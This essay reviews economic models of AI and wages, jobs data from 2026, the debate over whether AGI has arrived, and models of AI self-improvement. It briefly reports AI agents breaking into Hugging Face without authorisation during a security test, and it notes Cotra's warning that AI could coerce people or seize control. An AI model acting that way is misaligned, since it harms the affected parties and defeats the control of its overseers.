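Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing when students look confused. They rank these tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine would need to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs almost none, while walking over rough ground needs a lot. At this level of detail, new jobs contain no new tasks. Even prompt engineering consists of old tasks, such as writing a request, reading the answer and judging it.

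At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level keeps rising. The tasks also depend on one another, so doing a lot of one adds little value unless enough of the others are done too.

Automation then pushes wages both ways. Machines do more of the work, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but people who lose tasks to machines crowd into the ones that are left. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later. Let K be the amount of capital, such as computers and robots, and L the amount of labour, in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. Labour stops being scarcer than capital once the share of tasks that machines can do, Φ, reaches

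Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

From then on, an extra worker adds exactly as much as an extra unit of capital and earns the same. With equal amounts of labour and capital, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at 10/11, or about 91%. In the second case, if tasks depend strongly on one another, the formulas give these results:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage | Output |
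|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 87% | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The wage rises almost sevenfold, then falls by 85% while the share of tasks done by machines grows from 82% to 91%. Only people can do the remaining 9%, but there is no longer enough of that work to keep labour scarce. So wages can collapse before AGI exists in Korinek and Suh's sense, and people can start to be treated as interchangeable with machines while every AI system in the economy is still pre-AGI.

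In reality capital grows too, and more capital raises the level of automation at which wages collapse. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If tasks have no maximum complexity and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year, output grows about 2% a year and wages almost keep up, indefinitely. If there is a maximum and machines reach it in 20 years, wages rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are over, while output ends up growing 18% a year. If machines need only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, when investment has caught up.

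A lot depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. The brain's finite computing capacity suggests that it does. But people may choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. In the 20-year version, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start holding automation back after year 14. Wages would then keep rising, but the country would eventually forgo almost all of its potential output.

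Even an endless supply of human tasks may not protect wages. In one simulation where production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. But automated research makes both workers and machines more productive, which can raise wages even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but model them separately, so their paper doesn't show which would be stronger.

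### What people earn when computing power can replace them

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, starts later, when AGI already exists and computers can do any job with some finite amount of computing power. He asks which jobs are worth that computing power.

Bottleneck work is work that the economy needs in order to keep growing. Likely examples include science, national security, and the production of energy and food. Supplementary work is work that people value but growth doesn't depend on, such as crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people doing any part of it would hold back the rest. Some supplementary work may stay human forever, because the people who do it earn too little to be worth replacing.

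If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker whose job takes c units to reproduce earns

w = A × c

People in supplementary jobs that computers haven't taken over earn less than this, because otherwise it would be profitable to replace them with computers. Labour's share of national income is at most H/(Q + H).

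Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and one unit of computing power can do the work of one worker, which produces $50,000 a year. With 100 units of computing power, output is $10 million a year and workers get half of it. If computing power grows to 10,000 units, output rises to $505 million and the workers' share falls to about 1%, though each worker still earns $50,000.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market the group's total pay couldn't fall below its earlier level. The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

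Much of the apparent conflict between this result and Korinek and Suh's collapse comes from the starting point. Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no computing power. In the table above, too, the wage after the collapse is no lower than it was with no automation. But workers today would compare it with today's wage, which machines have already raised. Korinek and Suh's simulations start from an economy in which labour gets 66% of income, roughly as it does now, and the wage falls by nearly two-thirds in the collapse, from about 1.4 to 0.5. Restrepo's more comforting result is therefore compatible with most people being paid much less than they are today, though they might also own some of the computers.

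Wages during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each job only when they have enough to spare, and total wages rise smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but good algorithms are scarce, firms adopt each new algorithm as soon as it is discovered, and the wages of the people it replaces can drop suddenly.

### The first AGI in an old economy

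Both models allow for some delay between AI becoming able to do a task and actually doing it. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh let firms build computers for newly automatable tasks before those computers can replace anyone. In Restrepo's model, firms wait until automation is worth its cost. But neither model includes the time a hospital needs to rewrite its procedures, satisfy a regulator and find out whether it can trust the system. Korinek and Suh leave such adjustment costs, which could be large, to future work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption takes decades.

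Even without these obstacles, the first AGI would have little effect on a large economy. Suppose one data centre can run 100,000 copies of it, each doing one person's work, in a country with 160 million workers. The copies would add less than 0.1% to the workforce, so the economy would still be almost entirely pre-AGI even though the system itself is post-AGI. If the number of copies then grew tenfold a year, it would match the human workforce after about 3.2 years. By then developers would probably have replaced the first AGI several times over, so the systems that eventually transform the economy are unlikely to be the first AGI systems.

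An economic definition of AGI moves the threshold to that later date. METR notes that some definitions require world output to grow by 10% a year. By that test, the first AGI could be several generations more capable than the first system that could do most people's jobs.

The models also mostly leave out AI that keeps improving after it matches people. In Korinek and Suh's main model, a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person, so a stronger successor matters only if it can do tasks that earlier machines couldn't. They do suggest that keeping human judges might be hard to justify if AI judges became demonstrably fairer. Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed for each job settles at a final value.

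One can still use Restrepo's wage formula to see what better systems would do. If a new generation halves the computing power needed for every job, each unit produces twice as much, but replacing a worker takes only half a unit, so the wage in the example stays at $50,000. If only translation comes to need a tenth of the computing power, and it is a small part of the economy, A hardly changes and a translator's wage falls by almost 90%, unless the translator can do something else. Uneven progress after AGI could therefore be much more dangerous for workers than even progress, and AI progress has been very uneven so far.

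### Jobs in 2026

Use of AI at work is common but far from universal. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of US workplaces use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that 35.9% of workers in Canada used generative AI at work in the year to March 2026. These figures count users but don't measure how much they use AI, so a firm that drafts one newsletter with a chatbot may count as much as one that has automated half its work.

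The strongest evidence that AI affects jobs concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analyse US payroll records from the company ADP. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier.

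Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, perhaps because AI is better at reproducing textbook knowledge than knowledge gained on the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign that workers have been displaced across the whole economy.

They can't establish that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology firms and has kept widening well after interest rates peaked, which makes interest rates and conditions specific to technology firms less likely explanations. But it shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and national surveys show smaller gaps.

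Statistics Canada's researchers are more doubtful. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, they say it is unclear whether recent trends reflect AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. A newer study from the agency found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

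Researchers at the Bank of Canada studied the same country and found a pattern closer to the American one. Unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers already in those occupations lose or leave their jobs about as often as anyone else. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. The Canadian findings conflict less than they appear to, because total employment can grow while newcomers to an occupation struggle to find work. The main disagreement is about how much of that difficulty is due to AI, and none of these studies can settle it.

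Goldman Sachs instead counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI. It found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, which is where the Stanford and Bank of Canada researchers found the change. It also depends on what companies choose to tell the public, and AI is a more flattering reason for layoffs than weak sales. In a separate count that Lichtenberg cites, employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. AI didn't become less capable between those months, so such counts are a poor guide to how close an economy is to being post-AGI.

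None of this resembles the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations. In both models, wages adjust until everyone has work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that so far employment has changed but base pay mostly hasn't, so looking only at wages would miss most of what is happening to young workers.

Investment, the other side of Korinek and Suh's race, is easier to see. US spending on AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to about 2.1% of national output. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than all the layoffs it counted. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and the computers inside can then be used for work that other people do.

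## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether AGI has arrived

The economy of late 2026 is still pre-AGI, but some people think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said so about the chatbots of 2023, and others joined them in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, called o3 a jagged AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report both remarks in *AGI is not a milestone* and don't think they are crazy. OpenAI had trained o3 to search the web and use tools while reasoning, so it could compare products much as a shopper does, by reading some reviews, working out which features matter and then changing the shortlist.

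Neither man offered a test that others could apply, but the policy analyst Dean Ball did. He said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, because the model couldn't yet do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

In December 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that nobody had ever defined AGI, and proposed agreeing that "AGI kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He didn't name a system, and he seems to have been offering to end an argument rather than claiming that a particular machine had passed a test. He wanted to talk about superintelligence instead, and suggested defining it as a system that would be a better US president, company head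 or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even a person with AI to help. That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because someone who has the system can always follow its advice, so the system does better alone only if human involvement makes the results worse.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has made the most prominent declarations that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would take for AI to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang thought AI could do it already, and that he added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Huang also said there was zero chance of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia.

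On 26 August Huang told investors that milestones like AGI were "kind of senseless at this point". Eleven days later he congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and wrote, "AGI has arrived." Duprey (2026) quotes the whole post in *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"*. The post mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips used in training but doesn't define AGI. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already proclaimed an "AGI era" when the company launched Astra.

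Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, responded by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly does, as Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just reached $96 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The bigger problem is that Huang's post contained nothing anyone could check, since an incentive alone doesn't make a claim false.

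Marcus has offered a more definite test, a list of ten tasks for AI that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, which almost any adult can do, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which hardly anyone can do. A system could therefore pass Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI and still fail Marcus and Brundage's.

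If o3 was AGI, then the first AGI was weaker than later ones. METR measured a time horizon of about 90 minutes for o3 and, with a newer set of tasks, about a working week for Astra. That is roughly 27 times as long, after 17 months.

### Jaggedness

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that people disagree because AI's abilities are uneven. AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so it may meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. If it had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the usual definitions at about the same time.

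In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd checked the models of early 2026 against four leading definitions of AGI and concluded that they met none. The models knew more languages than any human and wrote software like experts, but they were worse than almost everyone at piloting a drone, dealing with a customer who was trying to cheat them, and judging how confident to be in a statement. Todd also listed projects longer than a couple of days among their weaknesses, but Astra's results have since made that item out of date, at least for software.

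Someone who programs all day sees the strengths in this profile. The economist Basil Halperin saw a weakness when he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It scores systems on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, divided among narrower skills, and a system with all 100 points is AGI. Assessors adapt tests made for people. To test long-term memory storage, for example, they might mention an address to the system and ask for it later in the day.

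| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

People can draw at least three conclusions from the GPT-5 column. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and writing, so it looks like AGI to a person who needs those skills. Judged by its total score, it is a little over halfway to AGI. Judged by its weakest skill, it has made no progress toward AGI, because it scores zero for storing new memories.

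The total is also easy to misread because it averages scores across abilities, while AGI requires full marks in all of them. A system that was perfect except for having no lasting memory would score 90, which sounds close to AGI, but it would have to be retaught its job every day. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 the total rose by about a point a month, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But the score for memory storage didn't change, so the trend is no guide to when systems will have the last ability.

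The scale also gives no points for ability beyond that of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a model that solves famous open problems gets no more credit than one that can do school calculus. The scale is therefore nearly useless for comparing the first AGI with its successors, because once a system scores 100, no later system can score higher, however much stronger it is.

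The project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still lists GPT-5's score of 57 as the latest total. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with the right software around it, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks in every area.

Jaggedness also appears within a single skill, when a model gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose a model answers each easy question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It will then answer a question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86), so it will get about one easy question in seven wrong at least once in five tries. An optimist can point to the 97% and a sceptic to the one in seven, and although both are right, they would probably still disagree about whether to call the model AGI.

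Small error rates matter even more in long jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes a 50-step task without a mistake only 22% of the time, compared with 95% of the time if its accuracy per step is 99.9%.

Some of the dispute is about whether behaviour is enough to show intelligence, and has little to do with jaggedness. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence, partly because it can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs of people, including photographs they have never seen, but that doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else.

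Their better example is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. The process is worth examining because it helps predict where the behaviour will go wrong. If two processes led to equally good behaviour even in unfamiliar situations, the difference between them would matter much less for a definition based on what a system can do.

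Other parts of the reply quickly became outdated. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggled with long tasks and that AI's early proofs of open problems mostly recombined known techniques. Since the Navier–Stokes result and Astra's week-long tasks, their argument depends mainly on reliability.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think both camps are arguing about something that doesn't matter. The atomic bomb was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project, they argue, because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate. They expect AGI to have no such obvious moment of arrival, and they don't think any level of general capability will have sudden effects. So they see no reason for businesses or governments to do anything differently when a company announces that it has built AGI.

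The reaction to Astra fits this well. Within weeks of its launch, Huang and Brockman had said that AGI was here and Legg had said that it wasn't, which could hardly have happened with a bomb. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%. Those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, but an analyst quoted by Roytburg put such gains down to OpenAI regaining the lead over its rivals. (A declaration could have had legal effects under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft.)

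Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so it takes higher rates to persuade them to. As a rule of thumb, he says, each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed AI companies' boldest forecasts, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, when they were below zero, but are still far below 10%. Investors may doubt that AGI is close, or they may think it will spread slowly, and current rates are consistent with either view.

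Specific abilities can have much sharper thresholds than general capability. When OpenAI's models went from never beating the AI Security Institute's hardest network to always beating it, a bank's security staff could reasonably act on the change, whatever they thought about AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy, because people had to design products, retrain workers, reorganise firms and write new laws. Even in the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year. Only a quarter of US workplaces use AI, and it has had little effect on base pay so far, so the evidence of 2026 mostly supports their view.

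Adopting AI may take decades in hospitals but much less time in software firms. A client who buys a 3D model or a logo from a freelancer sends a brief and gets back some files, and can switch to an AI supplier without reorganising anything. AI agents have improved very quickly at projects like these. Cotra makes a similar point about AI companies, which face few regulations and are already trying to automate their own research, and doubts that obstacles to adoption would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

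Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, since knowledge about AI spreads fast. Newer evidence strengthens their case. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between the two countries' best models has almost closed. The stronger systems that follow the first AGI may well come from its builder's competitors.

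Their third argument distinguishes capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is given, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people decide how much power to give a system. A model that could run a company has no power over one until somebody gives it passwords and a budget. They conclude that people can keep AI as a tool at any level of capability, and that companies will mostly want to, because unsupervised AI is bad for business.

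The distinction is sound, but a system's capability can affect how much power it has. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot calls the breach unauthorised, so nobody had decided to give the agents that access. A system that is good enough at finding security holes can acquire power that its designers never meant it to have, so whether "we can choose" depends on how good the security is. The breach also counts against treating AGI as the moment when danger begins, because by most definitions these agents were pre-AGI.

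Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can recognise AGI only in hindsight, because AGI matters for its effects, and those depend on what society does with a system after its release. They think it is a category error to ask in a laboratory whether AI outperforms people at their jobs. For example, a medical researcher's job can include experiments on patients, and an AI that isn't allowed to run them can't do that job, however capable it is.

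This argument goes too far. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real commissions before any client has to depend on it, and gives results in weeks rather than decades, though it can't represent most jobs. Hindsight is also less clear than the argument implies. Economists have almost four years of payroll records since ChatGPT appeared and still can't say how much of the decline in young people's employment AI caused.

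### Vague edges

Toner similarly thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022 and recommends giving it up. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at its centre. This vagueness did no harm when the term was new, because all existing AI was narrow and listeners understood the general direction a speaker meant. Now that the best systems are inside the cloud, one person may use "AGI" for o3 with its tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a brain.

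Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied with an analogy to show that a region with vague edges can still be a destination. The Alps have no exact boundary, but a driver going from Hamburg to Zermatt knows which way to go, starts outside the Alps and ends up inside them. Somewhere in the foothills, the question "Are we in the Alps yet?" has no correct answer, but the driver can still measure the altitude, which is higher at the end of the trip than at the beginning.

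Philosophers have a method for reasoning with vague words, called supervaluation, that shows how much survives. Suppose careful people use a dozen definitions of AGI, each with an exact threshold. A statement is safe if it is true under all twelve:

- "A spam filter is not AGI" is safe.
- "The best system ten years after the first AGI will be stronger than it" is also safe if the frontier keeps rising, although the definitions disagree about which system was first.
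- "AGI arrived in 2026" is true under some definitions and false under others, so it isn't safe.

The rising-frontier claim therefore doesn't require an agreed definition of AGI. Dating AGI's arrival does, and the low-entry claim often does too, because the rule for combining skills affects how strong the first AGI is.

So Irving is right that a vague boundary doesn't abolish the difference between the two sides. But his analogy works best for systems far from the boundary, and Toner's complaint is about systems near it. The label "AGI" becomes useless when all the systems people have to make decisions about are borderline cases and something important depends on whether they qualify. In 2026, a safety law that applied only to "AGI" would clearly exempt spam filters, but it would leave every leading laboratory, the kind of company the law would be for, unsure whether it had to comply.

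The gap between when AI meets the loosest definition of AGI and when it meets the strictest also matters. It runs from 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig judged that AGI had arrived, to at least 2028 or 2029, when Demis Hassabis expects it to arrive. If the gap were only a month, few people would care about the exact day. But if METR's recent trend continued, the length of task that AI could manage would grow about a hundredfold between late 2026 and late 2028 alone.

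### Replacing the line

Toner finds two main uses for "AGI" and suggests a replacement for each. People who mean that AI still has a lot of room to improve can say so, or say "superintelligence", which is also vague but still distant. People who mean that the world will change at some point should name the ability they think will change it. The meaning of "superintelligence" may soon become less clear, though, because Altman's definition mentions three jobs, while the usual one covers nearly all cognitive tasks.

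Todd describes how the forecasting group AI Futures tried to do this with numbers. It defines superintelligence as AI that, in virtually every cognitive task, leads the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional. In chess, if the median professional is rated about 2,500 and the best human about 2,850, an AI would need a rating of 3,550, roughly the level of today's best programs. Few other jobs have a rating scale, so the definition is harder to apply to work such as diplomacy.

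Each of the milestones that Toner and Todd propose would answer a different question:

| Milestone | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all AI research | Whether new AI systems still depend on human researchers | How much faster progress would be, and whether AI could do other jobs |
| AI is as adaptable as people | Whether workers could retrain for jobs that AI can't learn | How soon employers would switch |
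| AI does most remote work at a skilled person's price or less | Whether AI can compete on cost as well as skill | Physical work, and how fast firms would adopt it |
| AI deserves moral consideration | Whether people owe anything to AI systems | What the systems can do |
| A self-sufficient AI population | Whether AI still needs people | Whether it would act against them |

Cotra proposed the last of these in January 2026, in the same newsletter as the reply to Ball. A completely self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs would have to keep the electricity on and repair the buildings. Later they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips and build data centres. They would also have to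 cope with shortages, pollution and solar storms. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

This milestone is much harder to define loosely than AGI. Plenty of people say that AGI is already here, but Cotra suspects that many of them would find the ten-year forecast absurd, so the milestone exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides. It also bears directly on the worst risk, that AI kills everyone, because an AI that did so before it could look after itself would destroy itself too.

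Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A model might be capable of running a chip factory, but AIs are not self-sufficient while humans still maintain the power lines. The first AGI, by almost any definition in use, would have no mines or robot workforce of its own, so the first self-sufficient systems will probably be later and stronger. Cotra expects the delay to be short, because chip makers and AI companies will race to automate their own work.

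Nobody can run the decisive experiment, so observers would have to go through the supply chain and estimate how long each mine, factory and power station would keep working without people. Planned Obsolescence anticipates an ambiguous period here too, when robots do most of the work, humans do odd jobs, and it isn't clear how replaceable those humans are. The argument would at least be about factories, which people can inspect.

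Cotra also warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safety measures in place. Before it became self-sufficient, AI could manipulate or coerce people into building what it needed, or take control of the world while still relying on them for physical work.

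## 2025 and 2026: how fast systems improve past the threshold

An AGI that can do AI research can help build its own replacement. Better software gives a developer more capable AI systems, which find further improvements to the software. Good described this loop in 1965 and Bostrom later wrote an equation for it, but neither had measurements. Researchers have since made some estimates of its strength, and in November 2026 METR published an assessment of how far the loop already operates at Anthropic. The strength of the loop largely determines how long the first AGI stays near the frontier.

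### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

Much of the debate is about r, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This ratio comes from the growth model that Shah and colleagues use, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Performance means how much AI a developer gets out of a given set of chips. Cumulative effort is all the research done so far, so a team of constant size takes longer each time to double it.

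In that model AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the speed of research is proportional to the level of the software. To double that level, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes as long as the last one multiplied by

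2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. If r is 0.7, it takes 135% as long. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good, and if the first takes a month, the rest go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27 days | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 41 days | 14.5 months | 4.5 years |

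In the top row, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the following three months, which is impossible, so some physical limit would have to end the doubling sooner. In the bottom row, r is below 1, which rules out an explosion on fixed hardware, but a thousandfold improvement in four and a half years would still leave the first AGI far behind later systems.

Nobody knows which row is right. In the Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, but the chess estimate of 0.83 implies that each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating once AI has taken over the research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement to flawed data and models. One difficulty is that AI companies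 have been adding researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced a given improvement.

The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* needs two more inputs. One is the initial speed-up in software progress when AI takes over, which the paper puts between 2 and 32 times. The other is the room left for improvement before software hits its limits, between 6 and 16 factors of ten. Drawing all the inputs at random many times gives these chances:

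| Progress at the recent pace | Squeezed into a year or less | Squeezed into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A good part of this comes from the initial speed-up rather than from the loop. If software normally supplies half of AI progress and chips the other half, then with chips fixed, software must improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years of progress in one. If every initial speed-up from 2 to 32 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a speed-up above six is 60% even with r at exactly 1. Nobody has measured the initial speed-up, because no company has fully automated its research.

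### AGI and superintelligence on one scale

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts AGI and superintelligence on a single scale and asks what shortens the time between them. On this scale, 0 is today's capability, 0.5 is AGI, 0.8 is superintelligence, and 1 is the most that the current approach to AI can reach. Without help from AI, the speed of progress is proportional to the square of the distance left to 1, so it falls to a quarter of today's speed at AGI and a twenty-fifth at superintelligence.

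The central quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would speed up further progress if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. An improvement leads to a bigger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and the effect fades over time if R is below 1.

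Burtsev runs the model with several strengths of feedback and a delay of six months before an improvement returns as faster research. The values of R in this table follow from the model's formula:

| Feedback strength, a | R at the AGI threshold | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
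| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by about 20 years but superintelligence by 91, because its effect accumulates all the way to superintelligence. Two people could therefore disagree by only a few years about when AGI will arrive but by decades about how long it will remain the most capable AI.

In the most surprising row, where a is 3, R exceeds 1 only between about 0.11 and 0.30 on the scale, so progress is self-amplifying only well below AGI. The later interval still shrinks from 72 years to 12, because feedback speeds up progress even when R is below 1. When a is 6, R is still above 1 at AGI but drops below 1 before superintelligence.

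More money, people or chips speed up everything in the model without changing R. So rapid progress doesn't prove that improvement has become self-sustaining, and progress may look ordinary at first even when it has. The delay between systems limits how fast capability can grow. If R is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, the extra capability can at most double every six months, however many researchers are working, because each gain can lead to further gains only once the next system is built.

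Burtsev points out that these intervals are not forecasts. The 72 years in the first row deserves little weight because it comes mostly from placing superintelligence close to the ceiling, where progress in the model is very slow. If superintelligence were at 0.6, the interval without feedback would be 12 years. The 24 years until AGI comes from expert surveys with medians of 2047 and 2050, far later than the dates that Legg and Hassabis now give. A new approach to AI could also raise the ceiling, which would immediately increase R.

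Burtsev also models several developers who can learn from one another. In the model, three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Three that share improvements freely take 2.8 years, even though they put in 20% less research effort and none has an R above 1 on its own. If that is roughly right, the successor to one laboratory's AGI may depend heavily on improvements made by rival laboratories.

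### Chips, experiments and the outside world

The usual argument for slow growth is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If a company's research staff suddenly grew a thousandfold but had to share the same computers, most of them might spend their time waiting to run tests.

How bad this would be depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or running them at a smaller scale. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies, and got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. Labour could easily replace research computing power when they counted that power as a whole, but could hardly replace it at all when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest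 models. In the second case, a software explosion would stall unless the supply of chips kept growing. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, though, which would ease this constraint somewhat if small experiments remain informative.

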